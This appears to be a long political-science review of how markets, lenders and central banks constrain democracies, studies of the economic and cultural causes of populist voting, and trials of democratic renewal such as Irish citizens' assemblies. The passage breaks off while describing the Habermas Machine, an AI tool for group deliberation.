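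Monti's arrival did not end the crisis. Interest rates on Italian debt fell, then climbed above 6 per cent again by July 2012, and dropped for good only after Draghi promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. The economist Paul De Grauwe had argued in 2011 that euro countries were vulnerable because they borrowed in a currency they could not create. Spain was paying more to borrow than Britain, which had a larger debt but its own central bank. If he was right, much of the pressure on Italy came from the euro's design and the ECB's choices rather than from capital markets as such.

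### Greece, 2015

The left-wing party Syriza won the Greek election of 25 January 2015 with 36 per cent of the vote and a promise to end austerity. After five months of failed talks, Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras called a referendum on the lenders' terms. The ECB refused to increase its emergency loans to Greek banks, which closed on 29 June and limited withdrawals to €60 a day. On 5 July, 61 per cent of voters rejected the terms. Eight days later Tsipras accepted a new programme of up to €86 billion with further cuts and tax rises. Parliament approved the first measures by 229 votes to 64, and more than 30 of Syriza's members voted against them.

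This case supports Mair's argument best of the four, because a government asked its citizens a direct question and then did nearly the opposite of what they voted for. Tsipras could have accepted the lenders' offer in June, before the banks closed. He could also have refused in July, but then Greece would probably have had to issue its own currency. Polls showed that a large majority of Greeks wanted to keep the euro, so he could not respect both that wish and the referendum result unless the lenders gave way.

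Andeweg calls the July programme even harsher than the one voters had rejected. Many of its conditions were harsher, but the lenders also relaxed the budget targets, largely because the economy had deteriorated. Their June proposal required a surplus before interest of 1 per cent of output in 2015 and 2 per cent in 2016. The final agreement allowed a small deficit in 2015 and required a surplus of 0.5 per cent in 2016.

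Syriza won again in the election on 20 September, with over 35 per cent of the vote, while a breakaway party that rejected the agreement failed to enter parliament. Turnout fell to 57 per cent, so it is hard to tell how many Greeks had accepted the outcome and how many had given up.

### Britain, September 2022

Britain had its own currency and central bank, and no foreign lender set conditions. On 23 September 2022 the new government of Liz Truss announced £45 billion of tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. Her finance minister, Kwasi Kwarteng, had declined a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility. The pound fell to a record low against the dollar, and within days the interest rate on 30-year government bonds rose from under 4 to about 5 per cent. Pension funds that had borrowed against these bonds had to sell them to raise cash, which pushed bond prices down further.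 The Bank of England intervened on 28 September and bought £19 billion of bonds over the next two weeks.

Truss dismissed Kwarteng on 14 October. His successor cancelled almost all the tax cuts three days later, and Truss announced her resignation on 20 October. Throughout, she could have published a forecast, introduced the cuts gradually or matched them with savings. Bank of England researchers later attributed at least half of the fall in bond prices to forced sales by the pension funds, so better regulation of those funds would also have given her more time.

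Investors overruled Truss's elected government, but it is doubtful that citizens lost control as a result. About 81,000 Conservative Party members had chosen her as leader, and she had not put her plan to voters in a general election. Polls found that most voters opposed its cut in the top rate of income tax, so market pressure moved policy closer to public opinion.

### What crisis cases leave out

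*Responsible government and representation in the Eurocrisis* (Froio and Little, 2016) describes Portugal, Ireland, Italy, Greece and Spain as "extreme" cases of constrained government. Researchers can use such cases to study how pressure works, for example through a central bank's power to stop emergency loans, but not to judge how constrained governments usually are, because they chose the cases for the severity of the pressure.

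Case studies of debt crises cannot on their own show how often governments in general abandon major promises under outside pressure. Suppose that 20 of 200 governments face a debt crisis and that 16 of those 20 abandon a major promise because of it. If outside pressure leads only 9 of the other 180 to do the same, the rate among all governments is 12.5 per cent. If it leads 144 of them to do so, the rate is 80 per cent. A study of only the 20 crises would find 80 per cent in either case.

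Crisis cases also leave out governments that quietly drop a plan because they expect investors to object. Records of how many of their promised policy reversals new governments carry out would be fairer evidence, if they covered calm years as well as crises and identified which reversals lenders or firms had blocked.

### How much room ordinary governments have

*Global Capital and National Governments* (Mosley 2003) studied conditions closer to ordinary ones, using interviews with professional investors and comparisons of interest rates across countries. In rich democracies, investors watched a few indicators, above all inflation and the budget deficit as a share of output. They paid little attention to what a government spent its money on or whom it taxed, because default seemed too unlikely to make the details worth studying. In developing countries, where default was a real risk, they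 examined many more policies.

Mosley's finding implies that a rich country can have a generous welfare state if it raises the taxes to pay for it. The finding also helps explain the euro crisis, when investors began to see default as possible in countries they had considered safe. But the demands for changes to Italian employment law came from central bankers. Official lenders may interfere in more areas of policy than private ones, because they negotiate conditions that a bond trader could not.

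Corporate tax rates are better evidence that mobile capital limits governments. The average rate across the countries tracked by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, fell from 28 per cent in 2000 to about 21 per cent in the mid-2020s. Yet corporate tax revenue in OECD countries rose from a little over 2 per cent of national output in 1980 to more than 3 per cent in recent years. Profits had grown, more businesses had become companies and governments had closed some exemptions. Competition for investment seems to have held down rates more than revenue, though governments might have collected more without it.

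Welfare states have not shrunk, contrary to what the stronger theories predict. Public social spending in the OECD rose from about 15 per cent of output in 1980 to about 21 per cent in the 2020s. Part of the increase is due to ageing populations, so it does not prove that benefits became more generous. Rodrik himself found in 1998 that countries more open to trade tended to have larger governments, perhaps because their citizens wanted protection from foreign shocks.

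### Higher interest rates and industrial policy

Low interest rates loosened the constraint on governments in the 2010s, and higher rates have since tightened it. To keep its debt stable as a share of output, a government needs a budget balance before interest of roughly (r − g) × d, where r is the average interest rate on the debt, g is the economy's growth rate including inflation, and d is the debt as a share of output. With d at 100 per cent, r at 1 per cent and g at 3 per cent, the government can run a deficit before interest of 2 per cent of output indefinitely. If r rises to 4 per cent, it needs a surplus of 1 per cent. The OECD's *Global Debt Report 2025* put its members' interest payments at 3.3 per cent of output in 2024, more than they spent on defence.

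Governments have not always given way to this pressure. In September 2025 the French parliament voted by 364 to 194 to remove Prime Minister François Bayrou, who wanted €44 billion of savings. His successor suspended an unpopular increase in the retirement age. Rating agencies downgraded France's debt, but the country continued to borrow at around 3.5 per cent. In the United States, President Donald Trump paused most of his new tariffs in April 2025 after a week of falling bond prices, and said he had been watching the bond market. As in Britain, investors were resisting a policy that polls found most voters disliked.

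Governments also steer investment more openly than they did when Rodrik first described the trilemma. In *Shared Prosperity in a Fractured World* (2025), he argues that they can do much to create good jobs and clean energy through national policies, without waiting for global agreements. Cooperation on tax has weakened. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for large multinationals, and Ireland began to apply it in 2024. But in January 2026 the participating governments agreed to exempt American groups from its main provisions.

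Industrial policy is ambiguous evidence about who has power. A subsidy for a chip factory may show that a government can direct capital, or that a company can demand payment to stay. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 imposed conditions on the chipmakers it subsidised, including limits on their expansion in China. In July 2025 Congress went further against investors' interests by cutting back clean-energy tax credits on which companies had already based large investments, many in districts that had elected Republicans. That vote is hard to explain if politicians always protect private investment.

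## Natural experiments on populist voting

Many political scientists explain populism as a reaction to a lack of political choice. When the main parties offer similar policies, or a lender or central bank makes the final decision, dissatisfied voters can still support a party that attacks the whole arrangement. Several other explanations fit the same history, so researchers have looked for natural experiments, such as a surge of imports that hit some regions much harder than others. Most of these test whether economic loss causes populist voting, and very few test whether a loss of political choice does.

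### Populism as a response to depoliticised politics

The political scientist Cas Mudde defines populism as a "thin-centred" ideology that divides society into a pure people and a corrupt elite, and holds that politics should express the people's general will. It is thin because it contains little about what a government should do, so populists nearly always combine it with a fuller ideology. Alternative for Germany (AfD) combines it with nativism, the belief that a country should belong to its native group, and Syriza in Greece combined it with a form of socialism. By Mudde's count, populist parties of all kinds won an average of about a quarter of the vote in the most recent national elections in the European Union and Britain as of 2020.

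Mudde calls populism "an illiberal democratic response to undemocratic liberalism". By undemocratic liberalism he means politicians handing decisions to courts, central banks and European bodies, or settling them among themselves without campaigning on them. Immigration, for example, became an election issue in most of Europe only in the 1990s, because the main parties had agreed on it until then. When challengers objected, mainstream politicians often answered that there was no alternative. Tony Blair said in 2005 that people who wanted to debate globalisation "might as well debate whether autumn should follow summer". Populists reply that the majority may decide anything, which is illiberal because it leaves no room for minority rights or for courts that can overrule the majority.

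On this view, technocracy provokes populism. Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti, in *Populism and Technocracy*, argue that the two are also alike in rejecting party democracy. In a party democracy, parties turn the interests of different groups into rival programmes, and whichever programme wins under agreed procedures is legitimate. Populists believe that the people already have a single will, and technocrats believe that each problem already has a right answer, so neither sees much need for an opposition. This means a politician can be both. Bickerton (2018) describes Italy's Five Star Movement and Emmanuel Macron's party in France as "techno-populist" because they appeal to the people and to expertise instead of to left or right. In *Technopopulism*, Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti therefore reject the idea that the right amount of each would balance the other.

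If Mudde is right, populists should gain votes where technocrats have taken over decisions. But if weaker parties encourage both populism and technocracy, the two would grow together even if neither caused the other, so a correlation between them would be weak evidence that he is right.

### Chinese imports as an experiment

China's share of Western Europe's manufacturing imports rose from about 1 per cent in 1988 to about 7 per cent in 2007. Colantone and Stanig (2017), in *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, used this increase to test whether import competition makes people vote for the radical right. They studied 76 elections in 15 countries, and began by calculating how hard the imports had hit each region:

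Sᵣ = Σⱼ (Lᵣⱼ / Lᵣ) × (ΔMⱼ / Lⱼ)

Lᵣⱼ/Lᵣ is the share of region r's workers employed in industry j at the start of the period. ΔMⱼ/Lⱼ is the growth in the country's imports from China in that industry over the two years before the election, divided by the industry's national workforce at the start of the period. Multiplying the two terms and summing over all industries gives Sᵣ, the region's import shock in euros per worker.

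Suppose Chinese imports grow by €1,000 per textile worker and €100 per machinery worker. The two invented regions below have equally large manufacturing sectors, but region A makes mostly textiles.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of workers in textiles | 10% | 1% |
| Share of workers in machinery | 5% | 14% |
| Import shock per worker | €105 | €24 |

Researchers cannot simply compare these shocks with votes, because something else may affect both. If Europeans suddenly buy more electronics, for example, a region that makes them will have plenty of jobs and contented voters. Imports of Chinese electronics will also rise, so the region will appear to have suffered a large import shock without turning to the radical right. Colantone and Stanig dealt with this by using an instrument, a variable that is related to the import shock but should have no other connection with European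 votes. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They recalculated each region's shock, replacing its own country's imports from China with American imports from China.
2. They used the result to predict the region's actual import shock.
3. They compared the predicted shock with the radical right's share of the vote, looking only at differences between districts of the same country in the same election.

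A boom in Italian demand for electronics should have little effect on what Americans buy from China. The predicted shock therefore mainly reflects growth from Chinese factories becoming more productive.

American imports from China must predict European ones well, and they do. The test statistic is 19.2, and researchers usually want at least 10. The instrument must also affect votes only through Chinese imports to Europe, which no test can fully establish. This second condition would fail if robots replaced workers in the same industries on both continents at the same time, or if textile regions were already moving to the right for other reasons. Colantone and Stanig checked the second possibility by allowing separate trends for regions that started with, say, more immigrants or fewer skilled workers, and the effect remained.

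A region more exposed to imports than three-quarters of the others had an import shock €50 per worker larger than a region more exposed than only a quarter. That difference raised the radical right's vote share by about 0.7 percentage points. With separate trends, the estimates run from about 0.5 to 1 point. The effect is modest, though the radical right averaged only 5 per cent of the vote in these elections.

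Service workers and public employees responded to Chinese import competition about as strongly as other people, even though it could not take their jobs. They seem to have reacted to their region's decline rather than to personal losses.

*Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar method to the United States, using Chinese exports to eight other rich countries as the instrument. Districts that faced more import competition became more likely to elect a Republican to Congress in every election from 2010 to 2016, and the gains went to conservatives rather than moderates. The Republicans' overall share of the congressional vote barely changed, because they gained votes in competitive districts while the Democrats gained votes in safe ones. Counties that faced more import competition also moved towards the Republican candidate in presidential elections.

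In an earlier note on the 2016 election, the same researchers estimated that Donald Trump would have lost Michigan, Wisconsin and the presidency if Chinese imports had grown half as fast. But Yotam Margalit points out in *Economic Insecurity and the Causes of Populism, Reconsidered* (2019) that a small effect can decide a close election without explaining most of the winner's support. He argues that economic insecurity accounts for only a small part of the populist vote.

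### Austerity in Britain

Thiemo Fetzer's *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019) studies the British government's welfare cuts after 2010. The cuts were largest in places where many people claimed benefits. One estimate put the annual loss per working-age adult at £914 in Blackpool, a poor seaside town, and £177 in the City of London. Fetzer compared how support for the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned to leave the European Union, changed in places with large and small losses.

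In "Did Austerity Cause Brexit?", Thiemo Fetzer estimates that austerity raised UKIP's vote share in a district with average cuts by roughly 3.5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the election. He concludes that Remain could have won the 2016 referendum without the cuts, since Leave won only 51.9 per cent of the vote.

This design works only if support for UKIP would have followed the same trend in both kinds of place without the cuts. The hardest-hit places were also poorer and had fewer graduates, so they might have turned to UKIP anyway as immigration became a bigger issue. Fetzer therefore also followed individuals over time. In 2013 the government cut housing benefit by at least 14 per cent for social tenants with a spare bedroom. The people affected moved towards UKIP and became more likely to think that public officials did not care about people like them.

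### Separating lost income from lost choice

The trade and austerity studies compare places that suffered different economic losses. Voters in these places mostly chose between the same national parties, so the comparison cannot show how a narrow choice of parties affects the vote. Colantone and Stanig do offer a theory about choice, suggesting that voters turn to protectionist parties after concluding that governments can no longer tax mobile capital to compensate them. But they test only whether imports affect votes, and the effect would look the same if voters had never thought about capital mobility.

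Comparisons between countries give mixed results. Mudde calculates that populist parties gained 4.7 percentage points on average during the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The gains were only 0.1 points larger in the euro area, where governments could not devalue or set their own interest rates. The difference should have been clearly larger if outside constraints drove people to populism. The populist vote also did not change in three of the five countries that received European bailouts. Mudde thinks the effect may have come later, as in Spain and Portugal.

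Luigi Guiso and colleagues, in *Global Crises and Populism* (2019), come closer to a direct test. They find that trade and financial shocks raised populist voting more inside the euro area than outside it, and they attribute the difference to euro-area governments having fewer ways to respond. This is compatible with Mudde's averages, which do not adjust for how severely each country was hit. But euro-area countries also differ from the others in ways unrelated to outside constraints.

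Other researchers have studied how the main parties' behaviour affects voting. Jae-Jae Spoon and Heike Klüver (2019) found that European voters were more likely to leave mainstream parties when those parties' programmes became more alike. Kai Arzheimer and Elisabeth Carter (2006) found that the extreme right did better in elections held under a grand coalition, in which the main parties of left and right govern together. In Austria, the Freedom Party won a record 26.9 per cent of the vote in 1999, after such a coalition had been in office for nearly 13 years.

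The evidence from Germany is less clear. The AfD rose from 4.7 to 12.6 per cent under the grand coalition of 2013 to 2017, when over a million refugees arrived, but fell to 10.3 per cent under the next one. Support for challengers can also lead to grand coalitions, because the main parties often govern together only when challengers have taken so many seats that neither can form a majority without the other.

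A survey experiment avoids this problem. In *Does Austerity Cause Polarization?* (2023), Evelyne Hübscher, Thomas Sattler and Markus Wagner surveyed 8,800 people in Germany, Portugal, Spain and Britain and randomly varied the parties' positions on spending cuts. Cuts drove people away from mainstream parties most strongly when both the mainstream left and right supported them. This is the best evidence that a lack of choice matters in itself, though the respondents were not voting in a real election. It also suggests that the two claims overlap, since economic pain helps populists more when no established party opposes the policy that caused it.

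### The cultural explanation

Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart offer a different explanation in *Cultural Backlash* (2019). Younger and better-educated generations have become steadily more liberal about religion, gender, sexuality and immigration. Norris and Inglehart argue that older and less educated people who once belonged to a conservative majority now feel like strangers in their own country, and vote for leaders who promise to restore the old values. They found that authoritarian values and distrust of politicians predicted votes for such leaders better than economic circumstances did.

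Surveys that measure values and votes at the same time cannot show which came first, because people may also adopt the views of a party they already like. Armin Schäfer (2022) reanalysed the European data used to argue that older generations favour authoritarian populists, and found that older people were no more likely than younger ones to vote for them, and if anything less likely. In Germany's 2025 election, the AfD won about 21 per cent of the vote, but only around 10 per cent among people aged 70 and over.

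There is better evidence that cultural fears affect votes. In 2015 hundreds of thousands of refugees crossed from Turkey to the nearest Greek islands, and most left for the mainland within days. Elias Dinas and colleagues (2019) found that the vote for Golden Dawn, a neo-Nazi party, rose by about 2 percentage points more on these islands than on similar islands farther from Turkey. Since few refugees stayed, competition for jobs can hardly explain the difference.

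Economic and cultural causes are also hard to separate because one can produce the other. Colantone and Stanig's *The Economic Determinants of the “Cultural Backlash”* (2018) linked people's attitudes to the import shock in their region. Cameron Ballard-Rosa and colleagues (2021) found more authoritarian values in British regions that Chinese imports had hit harder.

The American results suggest how economic and cultural explanations combine. Autor and colleagues found that import competition made majority-white counties more likely to elect a conservative Republican and majority-minority counties more likely to elect a liberal Democrat. Economic loss weakened moderates in both, but which side gained depended on who lived there. They warn that splitting the data this way increases the risk of a chance result. Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *The Surge of Economic Nationalism in Western Europe*,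 also treat economic and cultural explanations as partly complementary, though they give most weight to governments' failure to deal with the unequal effects of economic shocks.

### Whether populists restore control

Populist parties can change policy without governing. Tarik Abou-Chadi and Werner Krause (2020) compared elections in which a radical-right party just passed the threshold for entering parliament with elections in which one just missed it. When the radical-right party narrowly passed, mainstream parties moved towards tougher positions on immigration and culture. Voters who cared about these issues therefore gained some influence over what the other parties offered.

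Populist governments have a poor economic record. In *Populist Leaders and the Economy* (2023), Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied 51 populist presidents and prime ministers who held office between 1900 and 2020. They compared each country with a weighted average of other countries whose economies had previously grown in the same way. After 15 years, income per head was about 10 per cent lower under populists than in the comparison group, and incomes had not become more equal on average. Populists often take power in bad times, so some of the gap might have appeared anyway. Voters also haven't lost control if they knowingly accept slower growth in exchange for something they want more.

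Populist governments' effect on democratic institutions is a more direct objection to the claim that populists return power to the people. Most people who vote for populist parties support democracy, according to Public Seminar's *Populism in the Twenty-First Century*, but the parties tend to weaken minority rights and the separation of powers. Jordan Kyle and Yascha Mounk (2018) estimated that 23 per cent of populist governments caused significant democratic backsliding, compared with 6 per cent of other elected governments. Christian Houle and Paul Kenny (2018) found that populists in Latin America had weakened courts and other checks on the executive, and had not increased political participation or redistribution more than other governments had.

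Removing checks on a government can make it more responsive at first, because fewer people can stop it from doing what the majority wants. But nothing then obliges it to keep following the majority, as Donald Trump's unpopular 2025 tariffs show. Popular control also requires that voters can remove a populist government when they change their minds, and recent elections show that they often can.

In 2021, Czech voters removed Andrej Babiš, a billionaire who had promised to run the state like a firm, and in 2025 they returned him to office. In the Netherlands, Geert Wilders won the 2023 election but needed three other parties to form a government. He left the coalition in June 2025 when they would not accept his asylum plan, and his party lost 11 of its 37 seats that October.

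Hungary was a harder test because Viktor Orbán had spent 16 years rewriting the electoral rules and bringing much of the press under friendly ownership. He lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar's Tisza party. Orbán's electoral system gave extra seats to the largest party, which helped Tisza win a two-thirds majority. With a smaller majority, Magyar could have taken office but not changed the constitution or the many laws that Orbán had protected with the same two-thirds requirement.

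## Trials of democratic renewal and the case against decline

Populist parties claim that citizens have lost power and promise to return it to them. Many scholars either deny the loss or accept it but reject the populist solution. Those who accept it propose new institutions, and governments have tried several of them. A reform can look successful because citizens recommend what ministers were already planning, so a good test of each trial is whether citizens decided anything that officials did not already want.

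### The golden-age objection

Theories of post-democracy assume that citizens once had more control, and critics ask which citizens had it. Crouch dates the peak of American democracy to the 1930s, when Southern states kept almost all Black adults from voting. As late as 1964, fewer than 7 per cent of Black adults in Mississippi were registered to vote. Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971. British voters elected 17 women to a House of Commons of 625 in 1951, compared with 263 out of 650 in 2024. Wagner (2020) adds in *Is there a crisis of European democracy?* that southern Europe still had dictatorships half a century ago and that many members of Western elites sympathised with the 1973 coup in Chile.

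Merkel, whose model of democracy includes the effective power to govern, has also asked whether the crisis of democracy is an invention. He noted in *Is there a Crisis of Democracy?* (2017) that talk of crisis peaked in the 1920s and 1930s and again in the early 1970s, when the left thought governments were losing legitimacy and conservatives thought they were doing too much. In *New Crises* (2021), he finds that no West European democracy had faced a threat to its survival in the previous five decades. He argues that established democracies kept improving until 2008, mainly through greater equality for women and better protection of minorities, and have visibly declined since. Kriesi, in *Is There a Crisis of Democracy in Europe?* (2020), likewise sees reason for concern but not for drama.

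Merkel nevertheless accepts much of Crouch's case. He writes that globalised capital "blackmails" governments by threatening to leave, and that roughly the poorest third of citizens have dropped out of every form of political participation. In his view, crises affect particular sectors of democracy, so a country can improve in one respect while declining in another.

That is also the best reply to the golden-age objection. A Black woman in Mississippi can now vote and run for office, but may still have less say over wages or banking than a unionised car worker in Detroit had in 1955. Crouch himself counts women's greater participation as an advance made since the peak, according to Daily Kos' *Colin Crouch's Post-Democracy and the Fate of Egalitarian Politics*. But this reply narrows the claim from citizens in general to organised, mostly male workers and economic policy. Even the narrower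 claim lacks firm support, since Gilens found that American policy followed public preferences less closely in the 1960s than in the early 2000s.

### Watching power and directing it

Another group of critics thinks that citizens have found new ways to control their rulers between elections. The Australian political theorist John Keane calls the result "monitory democracy". His *The Origins of Monitory Democracy* recounts that only eleven electoral democracies remained by 1941. Many writers of the time concluded that elections alone could not stop leaders who claimed to speak for the people and then crushed them. They came to see democracy as the constant public scrutiny of power wherever anyone exercises it. Keane's examples, in an extract published by ThePrint, include election monitors, truth commissions and networks that watch over coral reefs.

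The French historian Pierre Rosanvallon developed a similar idea from the difference between legitimacy and trust. Winning an election makes a government legitimate, but it does not make people trust that government. In *Counter-Democracy*, he argues that citizens have always organised their distrust as well as voted, and that complaints of decline often rest on "nostalgia for a largely idealized civic past". He distinguishes three powers, by which citizens oversee officials, prevent measures they dislike and judge officials who misbehave, in court or through the press. He wants these powers to support elections rather than replace them.

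Both theories describe real changes, but watching and blocking a government is different from directing it. Residents can go to court to stop a new runway, but no court will order ministers to build the railway those residents would have preferred. Companies also use courts and campaigns, usually with more money, and a veto is most useful to people who want things to stay as they are. Crouch anticipated the problem when he warned of a "negative activism of blame and complaint", a phrase Chakrabortty quotes. Rosanvallon also acknowledges the distinction, separating positive powers from negative ones in *Unpolitical democracy*, the last part of his book.

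Negative power can become positive power if it leads to a vote. Irish campaigners for same-sex marriage spent years in the courts and lost, which showed that they needed a constitutional amendment. They then lobbied politicians until they got a referendum. Keane's and Rosanvallon's theories are much stronger for issues like this one than for issues such as banking rules, which few people follow and which are unlikely to go to a referendum.

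### Three proposals for renewal

Crouch's remedies follow from his view that large firms have too much access to government. *Post-Democracy* called for strict limits on the movement of money and staff between companies, parties and the civil service. He also advised citizens to support a party while campaigning against it from outside whenever it ignored them. In LSE's *Five minutes with Colin Crouch* (2014), he argued that national democracy cannot reach transnational companies and that Europeans therefore need a more substantive European democracy. He had once advised citizens to cope with post-democracy, but by 2020 he thought they had to confront it. The weakness of these remedies is that politicians would have to pass laws against arrangements that benefit them. Crouch says this is why he wrote for ordinary citizens.

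The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe considers consensus the defect. In *On the Political* (2005), she argues that when the main parties of left and right agree on economic policy, voters lose any real choice and the far right can present itself as the only alternative. She wants parties to treat one another as adversaries who fight over what liberty and equality require but accept each other's right to exist. In *For a Left Populism* (2018), she urges the left to unite different groups against an oligarchy.

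Britain came close to trying this in 2017, when Labour under Jeremy Corbyn stood on its most left-wing programme for decades. Turnout rose from 66 to 69 per cent, and Labour's vote share rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With a similar programme in 2019, Labour won its fewest seats since 1935. Clearer conflict gave voters a choice, and many rejected Labour's programme, which is compatible with Mouffe's theory. Her remedy does less about outside constraints. In Greece, Syriza offered voters a real alternative in 2015 but could not carry it out.

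Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, thinks elections themselves are the problem, because they favour people who are rich, confident and well connected. In *Open Democracy* (2020), she proposes giving much legislative work to large assemblies of citizens chosen by lot. The members would resemble the population, need no campaign donors and soon return to ordinary life.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that people outside a randomly selected assembly would have to obey it blindly. In a country of 50 million adults with an assembly of 500 replaced every year, a person would have about a 1 in 1,700 chance of serving over 60 years. Citizens also could not vote the members out, which makes such an assembly less accountable than a parliament, though it may be more responsive. Landemore responds that citizens could propose laws and call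 referendums, which would restore some outside control.

### The Irish assemblies

Ireland has gone further than any other country in linking randomly chosen citizens to changes in the law. Its Constitutional Convention of 2012–14 had 66 citizens, 33 politicians and an independent chair. The Citizens' Assembly of 2016–18 had 99 citizens and a chair. Members met at weekends, questioned experts, discussed the issues at small tables and voted. *Deliberation in Constitutional Amendment* (Walsh 2020) traced all 28 of the two bodies' recommendations for changing the constitution and found that only three had led to an amendment.

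| Recommendation | Vote in the convention or assembly | What had followed by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow same-sex marriage | 79% in favour | Referendum passed with 62% in 2015 |
| Lower the minimum age for presidents to 21 | 50% to 47% | Referendum failed in 2015, with 73% against |
| Change the blasphemy clause | 61% against keeping it | Referendum removed it with 65% in 2018 |
| Let parliament legislate on abortion | 51 votes to 38 | Referendum passed with 66% in 2018 |
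| Strengthen economic and social rights | 85% | Sent to a committee that held no hearings |
| Let citizens initiate laws or referendums | 83% | Government refused |
| Elect at least five members per constituency | 86% | Government refused |

Walsh found that proposals succeeded if there was already pressure for change and the government had no strong objection. Support among the citizens clearly did not determine the outcome. Governments disliked proposals that would cost money, add untested wording to the constitution or reduce the power of parliamentary majorities. Since 2016 parliament alone has also decided what citizens may discuss, according to Democracy Technologies' *Citizens' assemblies not made to legislate*, whereas the earlier convention could add topics and chose to add economic and social rights.

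Changes that needed no referendum had more success. In June 2016 the lower house changed its own rules to adopt most of the convention's proposals for reforming the house (*What happens after a citizens' assembly*, 2018).

Ireland's abortion referendum comes closest to passing the test. The party leading the government had promised to have citizens review the ban before the assembly began, so the campaign group Involve overstates the case in *Citizens' assembly behind Irish abortion referendum* when it argues that a referendum was "barely imaginable" at that point. But Walsh reports that large majorities then opposed abortion on request, and that the assembly probably helped to put it on the agenda. Eighteen months later, voters approved the amendment after the government had published a draft law allowing abortion on request. The assembly may therefore have changed how far the reform went,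 though not whether it happened. Researchers have no similar country without an assembly to compare with Ireland, so they cannot separate the assembly's effect from a shift in opinion that was already under way.

Later results weaken the claim that deliberation wins referendums. In March 2024, as Glennon reports, 67 per cent of voters rejected an amendment on the family and 73 per cent rejected one on care, although a citizens' assembly had recommended reform in both areas. The assembly had proposed obliging the state to take reasonable measures to support carers, but the government's amendment promised only that the state would "strive" to support them. Voters were therefore partly rejecting the ministers' wording.

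The Irish votes also show a practical difficulty with Landemore's proposal. The assembly supported fixed-term parliaments by 36 votes to 35. With so few people voting, another random draw could easily have produced the opposite result. The government gave no response to the vote, but it would have had good reason to hesitate before treating it as the will of the people.

### France and East Belgium

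President Emmanuel Macron set up the French climate convention after a rise in fuel tax provoked the yellow vest protests. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 randomly chosen citizens looked for fair ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030. Macron promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulations.

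The citizens made 149 proposals. Macron immediately rejected three, including a motorway speed limit of 110 kilometres an hour and a 4 per cent tax on large dividends. His government then weakened many others before parliament passed a climate law in July 2021. The environmental news site Reporterre estimated that year that the government had adopted only about a tenth of the proposals unchanged. Ministers gave a much higher figure by counting partly adopted measures. The citizens gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

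The ban on some domestic flights shows why partial adoption of a proposal is weak evidence of the convention's influence. The convention wanted to end flights on routes where a train took less than four hours. The law set the limit at two and a half hours, which officials already wanted. Before the convention reported, the government had demanded the same limit of Air France in return for a rescue loan.

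The German-speaking Community of Belgium, with fewer than 80,000 residents, tried to make citizens' assemblies harder to ignore. In 2019 its parliament created a permanent council of 24 citizens, chosen by lot, who serve for 18 months. The council chooses subjects and calls larger assemblies to discuss them. Early assemblies covered nursing care, inclusive education and housing. The parliament must debate their recommendations and give reasons if it rejects any.

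East Belgium's council can raise an issue that politicians would rather avoid, a power that Irish assemblies lost in 2016, but it cannot decide the issue. A fair test of its influence would need several recommendations that the governing parties publicly opposed at first and later carried out. Their acceptance of proposals for better nursing care is weak evidence, because few politicians would oppose such proposals in principle.

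### Participatory budgeting and compulsory voting

Brazil's participatory budgets gave residents a more direct say. From 1989, people in the city of Porto Alegre met in open district assemblies, ranked needs such as paving, sewers and housing, and elected delegates who turned the rankings into an investment plan. A formula favoured districts with worse services. Poorer residents took part in large numbers, which they don't do in most other forms of political activity.

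Michael Touchton and Brian Wampler compared over 250 large Brazilian cities across two decades in *Improving Social Well-Being Through New Democratic Institutions* (2014). Cities with participatory budgets spent more on health care and had lower infant mortality, especially if they had kept the system for many years. But the cities chose whether to adopt it, and left-wing mayors who did so might have spent more on health anyway. Gianpaolo Baiocchi, Patrick Heller and Marcelo Silva partly addressed this problem in *Bootstrapping Democracy* (2011) by pairing cities where the Workers' Party had narrowly won with similar ones where it had narrowly lost. Participation usually grew where the party won, but in some cities the mayor's office kept control of the process.

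Participatory budgeting in Porto Alegre passes the test better than the assemblies do, because residents made real decisions about the money on offer. But their control over that part of the budget depended on the support of elected officials. After the Workers' Party lost the city in 2004, later mayors gave participatory budgeting less money and attention, and the city suspended it in 2017.

Australia made voting compulsory in federal elections in 1924, and turnout rose from under 60 per cent in 1922 to 91 per cent in 1925. Anthony Fowler's *Electoral and Policy Consequences of Voter Turnout* (2013) compares states that adopted compulsory voting at different times. It finds that the policy raised turnout by 24 percentage points and Labor's vote share by 7 to 10 points, because working-class people had voted much less than the wealthy. National pension spending also grew faster than in comparable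 countries.

A senator from the main conservative party had proposed the federal compulsory voting law, and he is very unlikely to have meant to help Labor. This is good evidence that voters rather than officials caused the change. Compulsory voting does not always have such an effect, though. Mitchell Hoffman, Gianmarco León and María Lombardi (2017) found that it raised turnout in Austrian states by about 10 points without changing government spending. High turnout also does not protect a government from business pressure. In 2010 Australian mining companies spent about A$22 million on advertisements against a new tax on their profits. The Labor Party replaced its prime minister within weeks, and his successor negotiated a much weaker tax with the three largest companies.

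### AI-assisted deliberation

Citizens' assemblies are slow and small, and some researchers hope that language models can make deliberation possible for far more people. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Its developers tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom and published the results in 2024. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

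1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how she would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the winning drafts, which the members then rank themselves.
5. The members criticise the statement they ranked highest, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised version.

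The voting rule compares every pair of drafts, and a draft that beats each of the others wins. The invented rankings below show what kind of draft the rule favours in a group of five.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Lower the age to 16 | Lower it for local elections only | Keep it at 18 |
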